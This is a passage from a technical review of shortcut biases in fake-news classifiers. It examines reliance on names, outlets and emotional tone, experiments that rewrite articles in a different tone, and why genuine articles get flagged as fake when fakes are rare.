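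Masking did not help on celebrity news. Accuracy for the classifier trained on MultiFC fell from 0.660 to 0.590 with Wikidata replacement. Murayama and colleagues attribute this to the different subject matter, since only 38.9% of the offices and occupations in Celebrity also occur in MultiFC and BERT would have learned nothing about the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the names produced the same 0.590 without using any Wikidata labels. The fall is only seven articles in a test set of 100, and it was not statistically significant.

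Wikidata replacement raised accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations of a training set and a different test set, and six of those gains were significant. Accuracy fell in the other three, all on Celebrity.

Some replacements were badly out of date. In one 2020 post, the program replaced the name of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014. The second most common label in Horne17 was "Attorney General of Arkansas", probably because Bill Clinton held that office in the 1970s. Better lookups might improve the results, but the success of simply deleting names suggests the improvement would be modest.

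Constraint differs from MultiFC in topic and kind of text as well as date. An experiment in an appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of time, with training on MultiFC claims from 2012–2015 and testing on those from 2016–2018. Wikidata replacement raised accuracy from 0.639 to 0.664, and deleting the other names as well raised it to 0.671. These gains are significant and support the idea of diachronic bias, but they are only 2.5 and 3.2 points, compared with 15.9 points on Constraint. Most of the gain on Constraint therefore probably comes from the change of topic and format.

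### Leaving out a topic, an event or an outlet

Another way to test for reliance on names is to leave the text unchanged but exclude every item about one subject from training. O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues (2018), in *The Language of Fake News*, did this with a neural network that detects indicative three-word sequences. They collected articles from one month around the 2016 US election and held out all 4,416 that contained the word "Trump". The network labelled 87.7% of these correctly, compared with 93.5% of new articles on topics it had seen, so its error rate nearly doubled.

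O'Brien and colleagues read the gap as overfitting to topics and the 87.7% as evidence that the network had learned the language of fake news in general. The gap is good evidence of overfitting, and the passage of time can't explain it because all the articles came from the same month. The 87.7% is weaker evidence of general learning, because the network could have recognised the style of particular outlets in articles about Trump too. All the real articles came from *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, and the fake ones came from blacklisted websites. The researchers removed obvious traces of the source, such as "Share on Facebook", but one of the words the network used to recognise real news was "sombre", a British spelling that fits *The Guardian*.

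Twitter15 and Twitter16 are rumour datasets built by searching Twitter for keywords from claims on fact-checking sites and giving all the tweets about an event the same label. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found that the largest event in Twitter15 was the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it have the label "true", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". A random split puts some of these tweets in training and others in testing, so a classifier can label them by the name alone. Because rumour datasets group tweets by event, researchers can instead hold out whole events for testing.

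Wu and Hooi compared eight methods using random splits and splits that kept each event entirely in training or entirely in testing. On Twitter16, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% with random splits to 44.3% with events kept separate. Random guessing among the four labels would give about 25%. Names do not explain the whole fall, because separating events also removes identical tweets and other wording shared between the training and test sets. Recognising another copy of a confirmed report can be useful, but it is a different skill from judging a new report.

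Labelling by keyword can also create a wrong association by mislabelling tweets. Wu and Hooi describe a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 that the fact-checking site Snopes rated false because its photograph was fabricated. The search for related tweets also found one linking to an authentic Reuters photograph of the disaster, and Twitter15 labels that tweet false.

A classifier can learn to recognise an outlet in much the same way. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* tests this on NELA, a collection in which every article takes the label of its outlet. With a random split, RoBERTa was 96.9% accurate. On outlets absent from training, its accuracy averaged 80.4% and ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which outlets the researchers left out.

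They then returned to the random split and shuffled the labels among the outlets. "Unreliable" now meant only that an article came from an arbitrary group of outlets, so a classifier could score well only by recognising where articles came from. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. With headlines alone, it reached 74.4%, compared with 85.2% for the true labels. The experiment does not show which words identified the outlets. They may include reporters' names and local places, but also phrases that would remain if names were masked.

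In the same study, classifiers trained on NELA articles from 2018 showed no clear decline in performance over the 12 months of 2019, which is some evidence that time is not important. This test is less suited to detecting outdated names than the one in MultiFC, because an outlet keeps its label when new people enter the news. The researchers caution that a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 might give a different result.

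### Changing the names a language model sees

Large language models can judge a claim without training on a fake news dataset, but they may still have learned associations with names from their other training text. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, tested this with claims about news from November 2025. Each claim came with a short background note and headlines as evidence, and the model had to classify it as real, fake or ambiguous. The researchers then replaced the names in the claim, note and headlines with fictional ones, so the correct answer should have stayed the same.

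When given evidence available three days after the event, one model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 77.0% to 71.4% accuracy after the original names were replaced with fictional ones. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the test claims and their answers. The copy was 99.9% accurate with the original names and 84.8% accurate with the fictional ones, so its memory of the answers depended partly on the names.

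*LiveFact* also reports that only 1.5% of the original model's verdicts changed on average. This figure doesn't fit the accuracies, which changed by more than five points in each of the six test settings, because a five-point change requires at least 5% of the verdicts to change. It is therefore safer to rely on the accuracies, which suggest a moderate dependence on names even without training on the answers.

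Replacements for real names need to be chosen carefully. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, found that placeholders such as "Variable 1" made language models more likely to label a claim fake, so they used plausible invented names with a short description of each person. Even an invented name may not be neutral. Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, replaced "Pfizer" with "VaxGen", which was also the name of a real vaccine company.

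### What is lost when names are hidden

Donald Trump restricted travel from China in early 2020, and Barack Obama did not. If masking replaces both names with "President of the United States", a true report of the restriction that names Trump and a false one that names Obama become identical. Any classifier must then give both reports the same label and get one of them wrong.

How much a classifier loses when names are removed depends on what other information it can use. A BERT model trained on older news has no information about who restricted travel in 2020, so the names would do little to help it check a claim about those restrictions. A language model trained on text about the event, or a system that searches for evidence, loses much more, because a search for what an unnamed president did will not show whether the claim is true.

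Replacing a name in the claim alone causes a similar problem. One claim in *SSA* is that Trump wrote in his book that being an atheist gave him an edge in business. The altered version attributes the words to a fictional "Rylan Thorne" and keeps the original label. A fact-checker could check the original claim against Trump's books but would have nothing to check the altered one against. Replacing the names in the evidence too, as in *LiveFact*, avoids this.

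Masking names also discards any useful information in a person's record. A system could instead receive the record as a separate, dated fact that its operators can correct. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested something similar in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, using the records of people who post claims rather than people named in them. All seven commercial language models in the study rated a claim as more likely to be false when the poster's profile listed two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. For six of the models, the increase was between 1.3 and 7.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

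A system could also keep two versions of each article, using the masked one to judge the writing and the original to look for evidence. ENDEF, the method of Zhu and colleagues, instead leaves the names in the text and tries to remove only the part of the prediction that comes from the names alone.

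## Emotional words and tone

A program can find and mask the names in an article, but emotion is harder to remove because it may run through the whole text. For years researchers also regarded emotion as a useful clue to fake news rather than a source of error, and some still do.

### Words, sentiment and style

Emotional words are the easiest part of tone to count. Sentiment is the overall feeling of a text, which programs usually sort into positive, negative and neutral. Style is the manner of writing, such as formal or chatty, detached or opinionated. A text's emotional words don't always match its sentiment or style. "A man murdered his neighbour on Monday, police said" has an emotional word and a detached style, and "Great, another hospital with no doctors" has a positive word and a negative sentiment. An experiment on sentiment is therefore only indirect evidence about single words.

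The most common tool for counting emotional words is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that psychologists built to study how people write. It sorts words into categories such as anger, anxiety, swearing and certainty, and a program counts how many words in a text fall into each. The count ignores context, so "killed" is counted even in "nobody was killed".

### Emotion as a recommended clue

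Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, used LIWC and other word lists to compare about 14,000 trusted news articles with about 60,000 from satire, hoax and propaganda sites. These articles form the LUN collection, which labels them by outlet. On average, an unreliable article contained 7.00 times as many swear words as a trusted one and 1.51 times as many strongly subjective words, but only 0.43 times as many numbers and 0.57 times as many words about money.

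The larger ratios partly reflect who wrote the articles. News agencies edit out swearing, and satire had the most of it. One of the examples of swearing, from the satirical *Borowitz Report*, is "damned to eternal torment", where "damned" has its literal meaning. The smaller ratios may reflect article length. The unreliable articles averaged about 724 tokens and the trusted ones 541. Rashkin and colleagues do not mention correcting for length, and without a correction, a word used at the same rate in both groups would have a ratio of about 1.34. The ratio of 1.17 for superlatives would then mean that unreliable articles used them less often per token than trusted ones.

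They also trained a simple classifier on words and short phrases to tell the four kinds of article apart. Its F1 score was 0.91 on new articles from the outlets it was trained on and 0.65 on articles from other outlets, compared with 0.26 for guessing. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to those outlets.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using 4,366 quotations that PolitiFact's journalists had rated individually. Adding LIWC counts raised the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier from 0.44 to 0.58 on the validation set. The same counts lowered the score of an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, from 0.58 to 0.57 on the validation set and from 0.56 to 0.52 on the test set. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had already learned some of the information in the counts from the text. If so, leaving emotion counts out of a neural classifier's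 input does little to stop it from using emotional language.

Giachanou, Rosso and Crestani (2021), in *The impact of emotional signals on credibility assessment*, had more success with an LSTM called emoCred, which they also tested on political claims rated by PolitiFact. They hypothesized that false claims provoke different emotions from true ones, and with different intensity. They measured emotion by counting emotional words, adding up the intensity of those words, and predicting how strongly readers would react. They report significant gains over classifiers without these signals, both when sorting claims into two categories and when using PolitiFact's full six.

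Giachanou and colleagues cite a false claim that more children drowned in bathtubs than died in gun accidents, and point to "drowning" and "killed" as words that can trigger fear and anger. But a corrected version of the claim would need the same words, just as a report of a massacre would need emotional ones, so such words are weak evidence that a claim is false.

Zhang and colleagues added the emotions of readers. Their "dual emotion" features describe the emotion of a post, the emotion of the comments below it, and the gap between the two. For each emotion, they score a word as

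score = negation × degree / number of words in the text

if the word is on the list for that emotion, and as 0 otherwise. In "I am not very joyful today", "not" counts as −1 and "very" as 2, so "joyful" gets a happiness score of −1 × 2 / 6 = −1/3. By the same rule it would get only −1/5 in "I am not joyful today", although most people would take that as the stronger denial. Zhang and colleagues add the scores of all the words and combine the totals with intensity scores, the output of ready-made emotion classifiers, and counts of emoticons and punctuation marks.

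They do the same for each comment, then take the average and the highest value of every feature across the comments. They subtract each of these from the post's own values to measure the gap between the post and its comments. In their data, posts with angry comments were more often fake than real, whether the post itself was angry or happy. They report that the features improved existing classifiers on one English and two Chinese datasets.

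The explanation for the second pattern has little to do with emotion. In the example given, a false post celebrates the resignation of Japan's prime minister, and readers comment that people should not believe rumours and should stop spreading this one. The comments are angry because the readers have recognised the hoax. A classifier that uses these comments benefits from the readers' fact-checking, which is useful but unavailable when the post first appears.

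### From clue to suspected shortcut

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, built on emoCred but suspected that classifiers used emotion as a shortcut. They studied BERT classifiers that label a claim true, false or mixed, given the claim and ten search results about it. Earlier research had found that such classifiers do as well or better without the claim, which suggests that they do not compare it with the evidence. On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, the macro F1 was 0.295 with the claim and 0.298 without it.

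Kelk and colleagues then tried to remove emotion and style. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives raised the classifier's score to 0.340 when it was given the claim, 0.046 higher than when it wasn't. They concluded that the classifier now had to use the claim. However, their best score, 0.344, came from a version with added emotion ratings, taken from a list that rates the anger intensity of "rage" at 0.911 and "interrupt" at 0.333.

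They take both results as confirmation that such classifiers rely on emotional style, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The first method kept verbs and adjectives, including words like "murdered" and "disgusting", so it did not remove emotion. The second method's success shows that emotion scores can help, not that the original BERT relied on emotion. All of the scores are also close to the one third expected from random guessing with balanced labels, and on claims from PolitiFact every version still did better without the claim.

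Chen and colleagues counted words from 18 LIWC categories in the Twitter dataset and found clear differences between fake and real tweets, especially in words expressing anxiety, positive emotion, negative emotion, tentativeness and internet slang. They give "crazy" and "amazing" as examples. Only five of the 18 categories are about emotions, or six if swearing is counted. The others include causation, certainty, seeing and hearing, so the paper's term "psycholinguistic bias" covers much more than emotion bias.

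Words from these categories make up 19.87% of the vocabulary in the Twitter dataset and 16.19% in Pheme. Chen and colleagues say the words' frequencies differ significantly between the training and test sets, and conclude that the words are unreliable evidence. They give no figures for this difference, although their conclusion depends on it.

A difference in frequency would not be enough, even if emotional words appeared in 40% of fake training items and 20% of real ones, with classes of the same size.

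| | Fake items with emotional words | Real items with emotional words | All items with emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Test set A | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Test set B | 20% | 40% | 30% |

In test set A, the words are half as common as in training but still twice as common in fake items as in real ones, so they indicate the same label as before. In test set B, the words are as common overall as in training, but they now indicate the wrong label. Chen and colleagues would need to show a change like the one in test set B. Such a change is plausible because the Twitter dataset covers a small number of events, so a few widely shared stories can determine which emotional words go with which label.

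Chen and colleagues give two examples from Pheme, both about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which show that violent words are a poor guide to whether an item is fake. The item labelled real contains "murdered" and "attack", and the one labelled fake contains "killed" and "assault". The "fake" item correctly reports that the suspects had died in a police assault, and is labelled fake only because Chen and colleagues counted every rumour as fake. They reduce the influence of such words with causal adjustment, which a later section explains.

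### Reversing the tone

The reversed-tone test by Wan and colleagues measures reliance on sentiment more directly. The researchers used a separate program to label each item positive, negative or neutral, and left out the neutral ones. According to their appendix, they trained classifiers on positive fake items and negative real ones, then tested them on negative fake items and positive real ones, though an example in their main text has the tones the other way round. They used the same test items for the classifiers trained on random samples. In both cases, they trained only a small network on top of BERT or DeBERTa, whose weights stayed fixed.

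The table covers 13 existing datasets. It leaves out RumourEval, which had only nine test items, and two datasets that Wan and colleagues made from quiz-like questions. They report accuracy as percentages, which the table converts into numbers of items. The first two columns of figures show the share of each class with a negative tone before any selection.

| Dataset | Fake items, negative | Real items, negative | Test items | DeBERTa correct, random training | DeBERTa correct, reversed tone |
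|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme | 30% | 29% | 29 | 26 | 9 |
| Twitter15 | 33% | 50% | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Twitter16 | 23% | 38% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| MultiLingual (short claims) | 34% | 46% | 35 | 24 | 9 |
| AntiVax (vaccine tweets) | 48% | 11% | 51 | 49 | 46 |
| COCO (COVID-19 conspiracy tweets) | 51% | 45% | 50 | 41 | 33 |
| Celebrity | 30% | 12% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| FakeNews | 30% | 25% | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| PolitiFact | 43% | 10% | 20 | 18 | 17 |
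| GossipCop | 16% | 20% | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| Tianchi | 20% | 30% | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Kaggle1 | 25% | 43% | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Kaggle2 | 41% | 18% | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The test sets are so small that the fall on PolitiFact, for example, amounts to one article. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that chance may affect such results, so they ran each experiment five times and reported the best run, but this does not remove the problem. BERT labelled none of the 16 FakeNews test items correctly after random training and nine after training with the reversed tone, a difference that makes no sense as an effect of sentiment.

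Some of the drops in accuracy are still too large to be explained by chance. On Pheme, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is roughly 74% to 96% after random training and 17% to 49% with the reversed tone. Across all 13 datasets, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 85% to 67%.

Nearly all of this fall comes from tweets and other short texts, the first six rows of the table. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 84% to 55% on these, but only from 86% to 83% on the longer articles in the other seven datasets. BERT's fell from 75% to 36% on the short texts and from 79% to 65% on the articles. This is probably because a 14-word tweet contains few clues besides its tone, while a long article contains many, including traces of the outlet that published it. AntiVax is an exception, since its texts are short but accuracy fell only slightly.

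The comparison also exaggerates how much sentiment misleads the classifier in some datasets. Every test item is either negative and fake or positive and real. In a dataset like AntiVax, where fake items are usually more negative, the randomly trained classifier can use tone to classify these items correctly. Part of the gap may therefore come from sentiment helping that classifier rather than misleading the other.

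Wan and colleagues describe the sentiment of fake and real items as similar in most datasets, but their counts show large differences in several of them. Fake items are more often negative than real ones in seven of the 13 datasets and less often negative in six. In AntiVax, 48% of fake items and 11% of real ones are negative, while in Kaggle1 the shares are 25% and 43%. With 500 items in each class, neither difference is plausibly due to chance. A classifier that learned from AntiVax to treat negative items as fake would have learned the wrong rule for Kaggle1.

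### Adding a tone on purpose

In a second set of tests, Wan and colleagues created the association between tone and label themselves. They had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite every item in a positive and a negative tone while keeping its content. For example, the positive version of a hoax about a shark on a Houston freeway calls it a "fin-tastic surprise", and the negative version calls it "absolutely disgusting". The researchers trained classifiers on data in which all fake items had one tone and all real items had the other, then tested them with the tones swapped. They did this for both pairings of tone and label and averaged the results.

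| Classifier | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the tones swap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3, no training | 58.8% | 52.6% |
| Mistral, no training | 53.9% | 51.9% |

These are averages over 16 datasets, most with equal or nearly equal classes, so guessing would score about 50%. BERT scored 9.1%, mislabelling about nine items in ten, which is possible only if it had learned a pattern that reliably led to the wrong label. The two language models had no training data from which to learn the false association, but they were barely better than guessing to begin with.

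To check what DeBERTa had learned, Wan and colleagues then tested it on two collections of text labelled for sentiment, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each. Training it to detect fake news on the rewritten items raised its accuracy at recognising sentiment by up to 26.7%, although it had never been given sentiment labels. This is good evidence that it had learned tone, not just an accidental trace of Llama 3's rewriting.

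The experiment shows that these classifiers can learn to depend on tone almost completely, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. Tone separated the classes perfectly in training, so the labels could have stood for either truth or tone, and tone was easier to learn. In PolitiFact, where the natural difference in tone is among the largest, 10% of real items are negative and 57% of fake ones are not, so a classifier that used only tone would make many mistakes in training. DeBERTa's accuracy rose sharply when Wan and colleagues mixed in training items with the same pairing of tone and label as the test set.

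Other features of the writing have a similar effect. BERT's accuracy was 8.8% when the researchers used formal and informal style in the same way, and 7.0% when they used simple and complex vocabulary. In the earlier test on unaltered items, they reversed the link between the label and an opinionated or neutral style, and DeBERTa's accuracy over 14 existing datasets fell from 87% to 81%, a smaller drop than for sentiment.

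### The case for keeping emotion

People who spread false stories have a reason to make them emotional, since strong feelings encourage readers to share. The link between emotion and fake news may therefore hold across datasets and over time. *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals* (2025) still lists emotional language among the signals that help journalists judge whether information is trustworthy.

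Zhu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *KEN*, go furthest in this direction. They argue that fake news tends to be negative and real news positive, and that one classifier should not treat angry and happy posts alike. Their system, also called KEN, uses text and images and has five small networks intended for different emotions, plus a component that weights them for each post. An additional training penalty pushes the system to classify negative posts as fake and positive posts as real.

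KEN's emotion components improved its accuracy modestly on both datasets. Removing all of them lowered accuracy from 0.935 to 0.918 on the Weibo dataset with images and from 0.934 to 0.912 on Twitter. Removing only the additional penalty lowered it by 0.6 percentage points on Weibo and 1.1 on Twitter.

It is doubtful that these gains come from emotion. The penalty compares the "emotion" component's output with the item's real-or-fake label and uses no emotion labels, so the component can learn anything that predicts fakeness. Removing it also makes the system smaller, which could itself lower performance. Zhu, Jing and colleagues tested only on the standard splits of both datasets, where a shortcut would also help, and did not test on items with a reversed tone or on later news. Their general premise also conflicts with the counts from Wan and colleagues, in which fake items were negative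 less often than real ones in six of 13 datasets.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, treat emotion more carefully, as one of several signs of manipulation, along with persuasive techniques and the casting of people as heroes, villains or victims. Four language models judge which of 17 devices each training text uses, five of which appeal to fear, anger, hope, anxiety or sadness. If the models disagree, the training target moves towards 0.5. A smaller classifier learns to predict these judgements, then uses its predictions and the text to detect disinformation. It can also show a moderator which devices it found.

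In principle, this approach avoids relying on isolated words, because a language model can distinguish a report of a murder from an attempt to frighten readers. It also suits Luo and colleagues' definition of disinformation, which covers only misleading content that someone deliberately promotes to cause harm or make money. Manipulative language is better evidence of that intention than of falsehood, because a true story can also be manipulative.

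ExTax was trained on two COVID-19 datasets and tested on those and three others, which is a stricter test than Zhu, Jing and colleagues gave KEN. Its overall macro F1 was 0.846, compared with 0.814 for RoBERTa. On posts, which all come from one of the training datasets, ExTax scored 0.955 and RoBERTa 0.927. On articles, which include the three new datasets, ExTax scored 0.797 and RoBERTa 0.758, but RoBERTa's score varied by about 0.042 between runs, so this difference could be due to chance. A language model prompted to look for persuasion techniques scored higher than both on articles, at 0.844.

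None of these comparisons isolates emotion, because Luo and colleagues did not report a version that removed only the five emotional devices and kept the other 12. Another of their results casts some doubt on the devices as a whole. When they used only GPT-5 mini's judgements, the classifier learned to predict them with an average F1 of 0.503 and detected disinformation with a macro F1 of 0.826. With Grok 4.1's judgements, the average F1 for predicting them was much lower, at 0.257, but the macro F1 for detection was slightly higher, at 0.838. If the gain came from recognising manipulation, better recognition should have improved detection.

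In one run, the full ExTax system caught 81% of fake items, compared with 60% for a plain RoBERTa classifier, but its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 11.8% compared with 6.9%. Luo and colleagues warn that the system could unfairly flag legitimate content, and recommend using it to help human moderators rather than as an automatic filter.

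## Why genuine articles get flagged as fake

A true report of a killing or a massacre has to use words that may be more common in hoaxes. Whether a classifier flags the report depends on the weights it learned, the report's other words, and the share of fakes in its training data.

### From a learned word to a false alarm

Suppose a simple classifier is given this true report: "A man stabbed a shopkeeper to death in a horrific attack, police said." In this invented example, a quarter of the classifier's training items were fake. Each word or phrase has one weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in fake training items to its frequency in real ones.

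| Part of the score | Share of fake items | Share of real items | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −1.10 |
| "stabbed" | 4% | 1% | +1.39 |
| "horrific" | 4% | 1% | +1.39 |
| "police said" | 5% | 10% | −0.69 |

The logit is about 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the report is fake, so the classifier flags it. An editor could lower the probability to 0.40 by deleting "horrific", which would not change any claim, but could not delete "stabbed" without removing the news. If "stabbed" had appeared in 8% of the fake items, the report would still be flagged without "horrific", with a probability of 0.57.

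The baseline also contributes to the false alarm. About 25% of the Weibo posts that Zhu and colleagues used for training were fake, compared with 2.4% of the posts from their working system. A classifier adjusted to that lower share would start from a logit of −3.69 instead of −1.10, and the full report, including "horrific", would score only 0.17. This adjustment lowers every score, so it reduces false alarms but also lets more fakes through. It doesn't correct the unequal treatment of topics, because a true report of a stabbing still scores higher than a true report of a school concert.

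### Changing the tone of genuine articles

BERT and larger language models have no fixed weight for each word, so researchers have to alter whole articles to test how tone affects the verdict. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. They then asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, whether each version was real or fake. They had not trained it on labelled news, so any link it made between tone and fakeness came from its general training.

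The GossipCop test set contained 792 genuine and 792 fake articles. Before the articles were rewritten, LLaMA judged 633 of the genuine ones to be real and flagged the other 159 as fake. The table shows how many of the 633 it flagged after rewriting, and how many of the 159 it stopped flagging. The rates in the last two columns were calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Genuine articles newly flagged | Genuine articles no longer flagged | False-alarm rate | Share of fakes caught |
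|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 20% | 34% |
| Positive | 260 | 18 | 51% | 55% |
| Negative | 299 | 27 | 54% | 64% |
| Neutral | 81 | 78 | 20% | 25% |

On PolitiFact, LLaMA classified all 45 genuine articles as real in their original form. It flagged 12 of the positive versions as fake, 13 of the negative versions and five of the neutral ones. These numbers are small, but the pattern is the same.

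Tahmasebi and colleagues concluded that LLaMA tends to treat neutral articles as real and emotional ones, whether positive or negative, as fake. They suggest that this is because news agencies try to report events neutrally, while fake news often relies on emotion to persuade. They had expected the model to classify positive articles as real and negative ones as fake.

The counts support the part about emotional articles, but rewriting genuine articles in a neutral tone did not make them less likely to be flagged. On GossipCop, 78 false alarms disappeared but 81 new ones appeared, and on PolitiFact false alarms rose from zero to five. The main effect of neutral rewriting was that LLaMA caught fewer fakes, down from 34% to 25% on GossipCop and from 22 articles to 16 on PolitiFact.

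LLaMA also classified the original celebrity articles poorly. It flagged 34% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine articles, a gap of 14 percentage points. With positive versions, the gap shrank to five points, so a flag was almost no help in telling fake articles from genuine ones.

In a separate test, Tahmasebi and colleagues imitated an attack by giving genuine articles a negative tone and fake ones a positive tone. The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa and SheepDog, which were trained on labelled news, and for LLaMA and Qwen, which were not.

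| Model | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, attacked | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.813 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.580 |
| SheepDog | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.706 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.544 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.468 | 0.414 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues call LLaMA the most robust of the four classifiers because its scores fell the least. On GossipCop, however, giving the genuine articles a negative tone raised its false alarms from 159 to 431, which is more than half of all genuine articles. Macro F1 fell by only four points because LLaMA also flagged more of the fakes once their tone was positive, which partly offset the false alarms. A platform that relied on macro F1 would hardly notice the increase in false alarms.

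### Is tone the cause?

The rewriting may have changed facts as well as tone. An expert compared 30 of the PolitiFact articles with their rewritten versions, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. An article with an altered quotation is no longer entirely genuine, so flagging it as fake is not clearly a mistake.

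If 30% of the negative GossipCop versions also contained altered facts, and LLaMA flagged every one of them, that would explain about 190 of the 299 new flags, leaving more than 100 unexplained. Altered facts probably caused far fewer flags than that, because LLaMA had no access to the original quotations and could rarely have detected an error. However, ten articles per tone are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if one in five neutral versions contained an error, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in ten.

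Another possibility is that LLaMA reacted to signs of machine writing. A language model had also rewritten the neutral versions, so they provide a partial check. LLaMA flagged the positive and negative versions of genuine GossipCop articles about two and a half times as often as the neutral ones, so machine rewriting alone can't explain the difference. When Tahmasebi and colleagues neutralised the positive and negative PolitiFact versions, macro F1 came within two points of its value for articles neutralised directly, which suggests that the final tone mattered more than the number of rewrites.

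SheepDog's results are harder to explain. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) introduced this RoBERTa-based classifier, which was trained to give the same verdict on an article in different styles. Yet on neutralised GossipCop articles, it recognised only 7.26% of the genuine ones as real. It caught 96% of the fakes because it labelled nearly every article fake.

Neutral rewriting had the same effect elsewhere, though to a lesser degree. It raised SheepDog's false-alarm rate on PolitiFact from 9% to 31%. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, neutral rewriting raised the rate from 43% to 55%, while the share of fakes caught stayed at 77%. On PolitiFact, SheepDog's false-alarm rate was only about 20% for genuine articles rewritten in the style of the tabloids *National Enquirer* and *The Sun*, lower than for the neutral versions.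 These results show that classifiers do not always take neutral articles for real.

Signs of machine writing could plausibly cause a classifier to flag a genuine article, because it can learn to associate them with fake news just as it can a name. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ten classifiers. Their training data contained genuine articles by people and fake articles by both people and ChatGPT, so every machine-written article was fake. On the GossipCop dataset, the classifiers flagged between 7% and 20% of genuine articles by people, and between 42% and 76% of genuine articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

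Two of the researchers found a sample of the paraphrases about as believable as the originals, rating the two sets 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 for apparent authenticity. When the team added paraphrased genuine articles to the training data, the false-alarm rate on such articles fell to between 5% and 11%, and most of the classifiers caught more human-written fakes. The comparison leaves out genuine articles written by people, so it does not show whether false alarms on those increased.

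ChatGPT's fake articles in these data also used fewer positive and negative opinion words than either the genuine articles or the fake ones written by people. A classifier trained on these data could therefore learn to treat calm language as a sign of fakery, the reverse of the usual assumption.

The effect depends on the training data. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) varied the mix of human-written and machine-written training articles. RoBERTa trained only on human-written articles handled machine-written news almost as well as human-written news. Adding machine-written fakes but no machine-written genuine articles made it flag paraphrased genuine news as fake far more often. When all the genuine training articles were machine paraphrases and all the fakes were written by people, RoBERTa caught only 4.4% of machine-written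 fakes, because machine writing had become a sign of genuine news.

This makes SheepDog's false alarms more puzzling. Its training included articles, both genuine and fake, that the language model GPT-3.5 had rewritten, some in a neutral tone, so machine rewriting should not have predicted either label. Perhaps the rewrites that Tahmasebi and colleagues used had different quirks or dropped details SheepDog relied on. Their experiment did not include a paraphrase that kept the original tone, which would have helped separate the effect of tone from the other effects of rewriting.

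Such a paraphrase would need to be checked for changes in sentiment. *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, a conference paper on fake news paraphrased by language models, found that many paraphrases differed in sentiment from the original despite a high BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The classifiers also detected paraphrased fakes less reliably than human-written ones. Experiments on machine rewriting may therefore change the tone by accident, and experiments on tone may add signs of machine writing.

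The LLaMA results are fairly clear evidence that emotional tone is one cause of false alarms, because the emotional and neutral versions were both rewritten by machine in roughly the same way. SheepDog's false alarms more likely come from some unidentified effect of the rewriting.

### Few fakes, many false alarms

Benchmarks like these contain as many fake articles as genuine ones, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would be in use. The live posts of Zhu and colleagues include 30,977 real ones and 774 fake ones. If a classifier had 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate on these posts, only 15% of the posts it flagged would be fake.

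In general, if π is the share of items that are fake, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On a balanced test set, where π is 0.5, the same classifier would have a precision of 87.5%. The classifier is no worse on the live posts, but they include 40 times as many genuine posts as fake ones. The table shows how low the false-alarm rate would have to be if recall stayed at 70%.

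| False-alarm rate | Fake posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 542 | 3,098 | 15% |
| 5% | 542 | 1,549 | 26% |
| 1.75% | 542 | 542 | 50% |
| 1% | 542 | 310 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 542 | 31 | 95% |

In practice, recall would not stay at 70%. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the cut-off, the probability above which the classifier flags an item, but this also lets more fakes through. A ROC curve plots this trade-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. AUC is the area under the whole curve, so it includes cut-offs that no platform could use, such as those with false-alarm rates of 50% or 80%.

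Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the standardised partial AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. If A is the area under that part of the curve, then

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005))

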